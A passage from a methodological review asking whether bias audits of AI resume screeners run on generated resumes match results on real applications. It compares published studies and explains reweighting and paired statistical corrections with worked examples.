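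## Do results on generated resumes hold for real ones?

Even a generator that covers every kind of career may write resumes that a screener treats differently from real ones. The most direct check is to run the same test on generated and real resumes, but few researchers have done so.

### The same test on generated and real resumes

Seshadri and colleagues tested the 525 resumes that Command-R had written and 1,175 real resumes from the web, which they got from Kaggle, a site where people share data sets. Four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral screened the resumes, ranking them by their similarity to a job posting. The researchers took the top 5, 10 or 100 resumes in each ranking, changed one thing in them and counted how many dropped out of the top group. The table gives the average share that dropped out.

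| Change to the resume | Generated resumes (%) | Real resumes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A name that suggests the other gender | 31.8 | 25.5 |
| A Black name for a White one, or the reverse | 31.7 | 25.4 |
| Spaces in place of line breaks | 28.0 | 15.4 |

The screeners were unstable on both sets, so that conclusion does not depend on the generator, but the size of the effect does. On the generated resumes, the effect was about a quarter larger for names and about four fifths larger for spacing. Someone who saw only the generated set would conclude that line breaks matter almost as much as names. On the real resumes, they mattered about three fifths as much.

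Seshadri and colleagues think the generated resumes gave higher figures for names because they were mostly about technology and overlapped more in content. Similar resumes get similar scores, so a small change in score can move a resume a long way in the ranking. Suppose the resume in tenth place scores 0.700 and a new name lowers its score by 0.002. It drops out of the top ten if the next resume scores 0.699, but stays if the next one scores 0.690. The researchers think the figure for spacing was higher because the generated resumes had tidier formatting, so removing the line breaks changed them more. One screener, Mistral's model, may also account for much of the spacing figure, since it dropped 73 percent of its top five generated resumes when only the spacing changed.

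The two sets differ in field as well as in who wrote them. The job postings for the generated resumes were for roles such as data scientist and firmware engineer, while those for the Kaggle resumes were in fields such as construction, fitness and cooking. A fairer comparison would have a model write one resume for each real one, in the same field. The measure also counts any movement out of the top group, whichever group gains from it. On the generated resumes, replacing a White woman's name with another White woman's name had about as much effect as changing the race or gender, so most of the 32 percent probably comes from changing the name at all.

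Generated resumes made screeners look worse in this test but better in Castleman and colleagues' test, where the share of correct choices was 0.09 lower on resumes that people had originally written. A researcher therefore can't correct results from generated resumes by lowering them a standard amount.

### Agreement on scores and on rankings

Researchers outside hiring have made closer comparisons, using tests that have both human-written and generated questions. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement, and DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating from a passage.

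Getting valid questions took several rounds of prompting. The final DROP prompt produced valid questions for all 16 passages in a trial, but for only about 89 percent in a sample of 100. The final figure for CondaQA was 73 percent. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared human and generated items without knowing which was which, and often preferred the generated ones because they followed the instructions more closely.

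For the main comparison, Gill and colleagues kept only generated questions that one of them had judged valid and that at least two of three people had answered the same way. They tested five models on both versions. The CondaQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures are scores out of 100 for how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Model taking the test | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
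|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote those questions, gained no more than the other models, so self-preference is an unlikely cause. A simpler explanation for part of the DROP gap is that the people who wrote the original questions had to find ones that an older model could not answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement.

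The five models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP, even though the scores on the two versions were furthest apart there. On CondaQA, where the scores were closer, GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Chance may explain some of the reordering, since some models were only a few points apart and the samples were small, but the difference between a 14-point rise for one model and a 0.4-point rise for another is hard to explain by chance alone.

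An audit may need generated resumes to rank screeners in the same order as real ones do, or to produce the same scores. Suppose three screeners pick the better candidate in 60, 70 and 80 percent of real pairs, and in 75, 85 and 95 percent of generated pairs. An employer who wants the most accurate of the three would buy the same one using either set of results. But if the employer requires 80 percent accuracy, only one screener passes on the real pairs and two pass on the generated ones.

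Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, measured both kinds of agreement on a larger scale. They took passages from twelve sets of human-written questions, had language models write new questions about the same passages, and gave both versions to thirteen models. Five of these models together wrote the main generated set. They report two correlations, each of which equals 1 for perfect agreement:

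| Question format | Correlation of scores | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Open-ended | 0.72 | 0.61 |

On multiple-choice questions, the models ranked much the same on the generated set as on the human one. That result may not generalise, because on open-ended questions the rankings agreed less well than the scores did. The two columns are also not quite comparable, because the score correlation uses each model's result on each of the twelve sets separately, while the ranking uses each model's average over all twelve, which removes much of the noise. Scores can also be highly correlated without being equal. The three screeners in the example above have a correlation of exactly 1, although each generated figure is 15 points too high.

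The choice of generator mattered more than the format. Llama 4 Maverick's multiple-choice questions gave correlations of 0.82 for scores and 0.92 for rankings, while GPT-4.1-mini's gave 0.28 and 0.75. GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100 percent. Majurski and Matuszek noticed that models did better on the very long questions some generators wrote, probably because the extra detail reveals part of the answer. Similarly, a generated resume that spells out every requirement in the job description could let a screener find the qualified candidate without inferring anything.

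### Name tests on real applications

A researcher with access to real applications can run a name test on them instead of generating resumes. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and they used the 801 that had both a resume and a video interview. They changed the names, titles and pronouns in each application to make eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They then gave each version's resume and interview transcript to eight models released by early 2024, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

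The models scored women moderately higher than men. They generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones, although Mistral's two models showed smaller racial gaps. GPT-3.5's scores followed much the same pattern when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or moved the job from racially diverse Texas schools to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

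The gender result agrees with An and colleagues' audit, in which all five models favoured women on resumes that a program had built. The racial result conflicts with the audit, where most models scored Black men below White men. Gao and colleagues, also using constructed profiles, found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names and men. The studies differ in the job, the prompt and the rating scale as well as in the source of the text, so these conflicts are weak evidence about whether constructed resumes mislead. They do show that real text doesn't give the same result for every job. Gaebler and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise, and recommend a separate audit for each use.

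Even these applications differed slightly from what people had sent. The researchers removed mentions of spouses, children and the applicant's ethnic background so that a new name wouldn't clash with the rest of the file. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, picked at random. A matched test needs these changes, but an employer's screener would have seen the original details.

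Gaebler and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the applications before any names were changed. Women received a 5 more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants received one more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better and the gender gap nearly vanished. With a cut-off of 3, the groups differed little. The gaps can't be attributed to bias, because the estimates are imprecise and real applicants differ in their qualifications. Removing names and pronouns changed the gaps only slightly. A simple classifier could still predict race and gender from the redacted files quite accurately, so leakage occurs in real resumes as well as generated ones.

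### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a deployed screener at a much larger scale, using records from its vendor, pymetrics, of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model trained on at least 50 of the employer's current staff decided whether to recommend them. Unlike the screeners in the rest of this literature, this one did not read resumes and was not a language model. The study therefore can't confirm or refute any finding about resumes, but it does show what happens to real disparities when an auditor averages over jobs.

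Across all positions, the screener recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the warning level of 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, looking for statistically significant ratios below 0.8. For Black applicants, 10.6 percent of positions met both conditions, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 and 15 percent.

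Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some low ratios by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction. Without it, 17.6 percent of positions would have shown a disparity against Black applicants. The true number of affected positions could still be higher than the corrected results show, because only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race and they left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. An audit of generated resumes across 98 occupations needs the same correction for chance results.

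Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary, explains the difference with an imagined tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so the two cancel out. In the actual data, dilution seems to have mattered more than cancelling. Only 0.5 percent of positions showed a disparity against White applicants, so the low ratios for Black applicants were mostly hidden by averaging them with positions where the groups fared about equally.

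The records also show what happened when the same person applied to several jobs. Among people who applied to ten positions, the screener rejected 4 percent from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large American firms, and found no more blanket rejections than expected by chance. They attribute the difference to a single vendor screening for many employers. It may also be partly due to the fictitious resumes, which Kline, Rose and Walters designed to be about equally appealing, leaving no weak candidates whom every employer would reject.

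### The mix of resumes in a perfect paired test

A paired test on generated resumes can give the wrong average gap for an employer even when every pair is flawless, because the average depends on the mix of occupations, as it did in the PNAS study. If women score 3 points below men in one occupation and 3 points above in another, the average gap is 0 when the resumes are split evenly and −1.8 when 80 percent are in the first occupation. If an auditor reports the gap for each occupation, each employer can work out the average for the jobs it fills.

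The mix of strong and weak candidates matters even when the screener lowers every woman's score by the same amount, because employers use pass marks to decide who advances. Suppose the screener takes 2 points off each woman's score and the pass mark is 70. The deduction harms only women who would otherwise have scored at least 70 but less than 72. The table compares a group of real applicants with a generated set made up mostly of strong candidates.

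| | Real applicants | Generated resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass (%) | 50 | 90 |
| Share within 2 points above the pass mark (%) | 10 | 2 |
| Women who pass (%) | 40 | 88 |
| Women's pass rate ÷ men's | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The paired test correctly measures the 2-point penalty in both columns, but the ratio looks harmless on the generated set when it is right at the warning level among real applicants. Researchers can avoid this error by publishing the distribution of scores along with the average gap, so that employers can see how many candidates score near their own pass mark.

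### Reweighting

When the generated set has the wrong mix, the cheapest remedy is to count some resumes more than others. Each resume gets a weight:

weight = share of its kind in the target ÷ share of its kind in the generated set

In the example with two occupations, suppose the target is half and half but 80 percent of the generated resumes are for the first. Giving those resumes a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the others 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 returns the average gap to 0. The weighting also makes the average less precise. With 1,000 resumes, the weighted average is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted resumes, because 200 of the 1,000 carry half the total weight.

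Reweighting can't correct for a kind of resume that the generator never writes, because the formula would divide by zero. If 3 percent of real applicants are returning to work after a long illness and the generated set has no such resumes, the weighted result describes only the other 97 percent. The researcher also has to know which attributes matter. Weights that correct the share of women and the share of resumes with career gaps separately may still leave the share of women with career gaps wrong.

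A further weakness is easier to miss. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review from November, point out that weights change how many units of each kind there are and leave the behaviour within each kind as it was. Their example works just as well with resumes in place of survey answers:

| | Real share (%) | Real pass rate (%) | Generated share (%) | Generated pass rate (%) |
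|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior candidates | 50 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Senior candidates | 50 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| All candidates | | 50 | | 52 |

The generated set has too many junior candidates, which lowers its pass rate, and overstates every candidate's qualifications, which raises it. The two errors nearly cancel, so the overall rate is only 2 points too high. Reweighting to the correct share of junior candidates removes the first error but not the second, so the pass rate becomes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 percent, which is 10 points too high. A researcher who judged reweighting by its effect on the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the weights were the problem.

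Generating more resumes doesn't reduce the second error either, and it makes the result look more certain. Hou and Wang calculate an example in which the true rate is 45 percent and the generated rate is 50 percent. With 100 generated answers, a 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value 81 percent of the time. With 1,000, it does so only 11 percent of the time, because the interval is narrower around the wrong number.

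### Correcting with real resumes and their twins

To measure how differently a screener treats generated text, a researcher needs at least some real resumes. In a paired correction, the generator writes a twin of each real resume, using it as the example. The screener then scores the real resumes, their twins and a large set of generated resumes.

Suppose 62 percent of the large generated set pass. In the small sample, 51 percent of the real resumes pass and 60 percent of their twins do. The generator therefore seems to raise the pass rate by 9 points, and subtracting this gives

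corrected rate = 62 + (51 − 60) = 53 percent

Unlike reweighting, this correction partly accounts for careers the generator can't write. If the generator turns every career with a return from illness into an ordinary one, the difference between those real resumes and their twins is included in the 9 points. But a sample of 200 would include only about six such people, too few to estimate the difference reliably for that group.

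The calculation relies on three assumptions. The real resumes have to be a random sample of the applicants the researcher wants to describe. The same version of the screener has to score everything. The large set has to come from the same process as the twins, with the same generator, the same prompt and examples from the same population. This last assumption is the easiest to break. Suppose the researcher has the model write the large set from job titles alone, and 75 percent of it passes. The formula still gives 75 − 9 = 66 percent, but that estimate is unreliable because the 9-point difference was measured on rewrites of real resumes, and the model invented these.

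Correcting the overall pass rate doesn't correct the gap between groups. If real resumes pass at 70 percent for men and 30 percent for women, and generated ones pass at 50 percent for both, the overall rate is right when there are equal numbers of men and women, but the generated resumes show no gap where the real one is 40 points. For a name test, the researcher has to put both names on each real resume and on its generated twin, and correct the gap. If the gap is −2 points in the large generated set, −1 on the real resumes and −2.5 on their twins, the corrected gap is −2 + (−1 + 2.5) = −0.5 points.

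### How this differs from prediction-powered inference

The formula resembles prediction-powered inference, an established method in which all the inputs are real and only some of the judgments about them are predicted. A researcher might have 10,000 real resumes but enough money for recruiters to judge only 200 of them. A model predicts the recruiters' verdicts on all 10,000, and the 200 real verdicts show how far off the predictions are.

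In a test of a screener, real resumes are usually scarce, while verdicts are easy to get because the researcher only has to run the screener. The screener's verdict on a generated resume is its actual decision about a document that no applicant sent, rather than a guess. A researcher who has 10,000 real resumes and permission to use them would do better to run the screener on those.

In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) present the published method closest to the paired correction. They note that earlier work on prediction-powered inference does not cover generated texts, and that simply adding such texts to the real ones rules out any statistical guarantee unless the generator is perfect. In their method, the model writes each synthetic text from one particular real text, so the researcher can learn from the pairs how much the synthetic results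 reveal about the real ones. They apply it to social-science texts, for which a model also guesses the labels, and not to resumes.

Their design needs a large number of real texts to generate from, which limits its use in hiring. It would suit an employer that holds 10,000 applications it can't share. The employer could run the generator on its own computers, release the twins, and ask 200 randomly chosen applicants for permission to release their originals too. The twins would have to differ enough from the originals to protect applicants' privacy, but the more they differ, the less we can learn from them about how the screener treats real applicants.

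### Does the correction make the estimate more precise?

The researcher could ignore the generated resumes and report the 51 percent pass rate on the 200 real ones, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The correction is worthwhile only if it gives a smaller standard error, which depends on how often the screener gives a resume and its twin the same result. The table assumes 10,000 generated resumes.

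| | Both pass in 46% of pairs | Both pass in 36% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real resumes only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Full correction | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Tuned correction | 2.8 | 3.4 |

If the results for a resume and its twin were unrelated, both would pass in about 31 percent of pairs. At 36 percent they are only weakly related, and the full correction adds more noise than it removes. A tuned correction avoids this by giving the generated resumes only as much influence as they deserve:

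corrected rate = 51 + λ × (62 − 60)

Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the generated resumes. The best value is close to the covariance between the real and twin results divided by the variance of the twin results. This is about 0.63 in the first column, which gives a corrected rate of 52.3 percent, and 0.22 in the second, which gives 51.4 percent. Byun and colleagues' method finds suitable weights automatically. In large samples, it does no worse than using the real data alone, even when the synthetic texts are useless.

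Survey evidence suggests modest gains. Hou and Wang found 27 studies that compared language models' survey answers or predictions with human results, but only two tested whether confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. In one of these, by Krsteski and colleagues, a tuned correction for an average of people's diets made 200 real answers as informative as about 228, a 14 percent gain, while the full correction reduced precision. Those corrections started from real people's profiles, so twins of whole resumes could do better or worse.

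The review also reports that GPT-4's predictions for a large set of American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the observed effects, but were too large on average. The calibration slope was 0.56, so a predicted difference of 10 points corresponded to an observed one of roughly 5.6. Such predictions can help a researcher choose which signals to test first, but would mislead one who used them to decide how many resumes the test needs.

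All of these standard errors assume that the real resumes are a random sample, which they rarely are in hiring research. People who donate a CV or post one in a forum may write differently from those who don't. Hou and Wang show how to express this doubt as a range. If the difference between real resumes and their twins could be up to 5 points larger or smaller among applicants in general than among donors with similar attributes, the corrected 53 percent could be between 48 and 58 percent, before sampling error. Collecting more CVs from the same kind of donor would not narrow that range.
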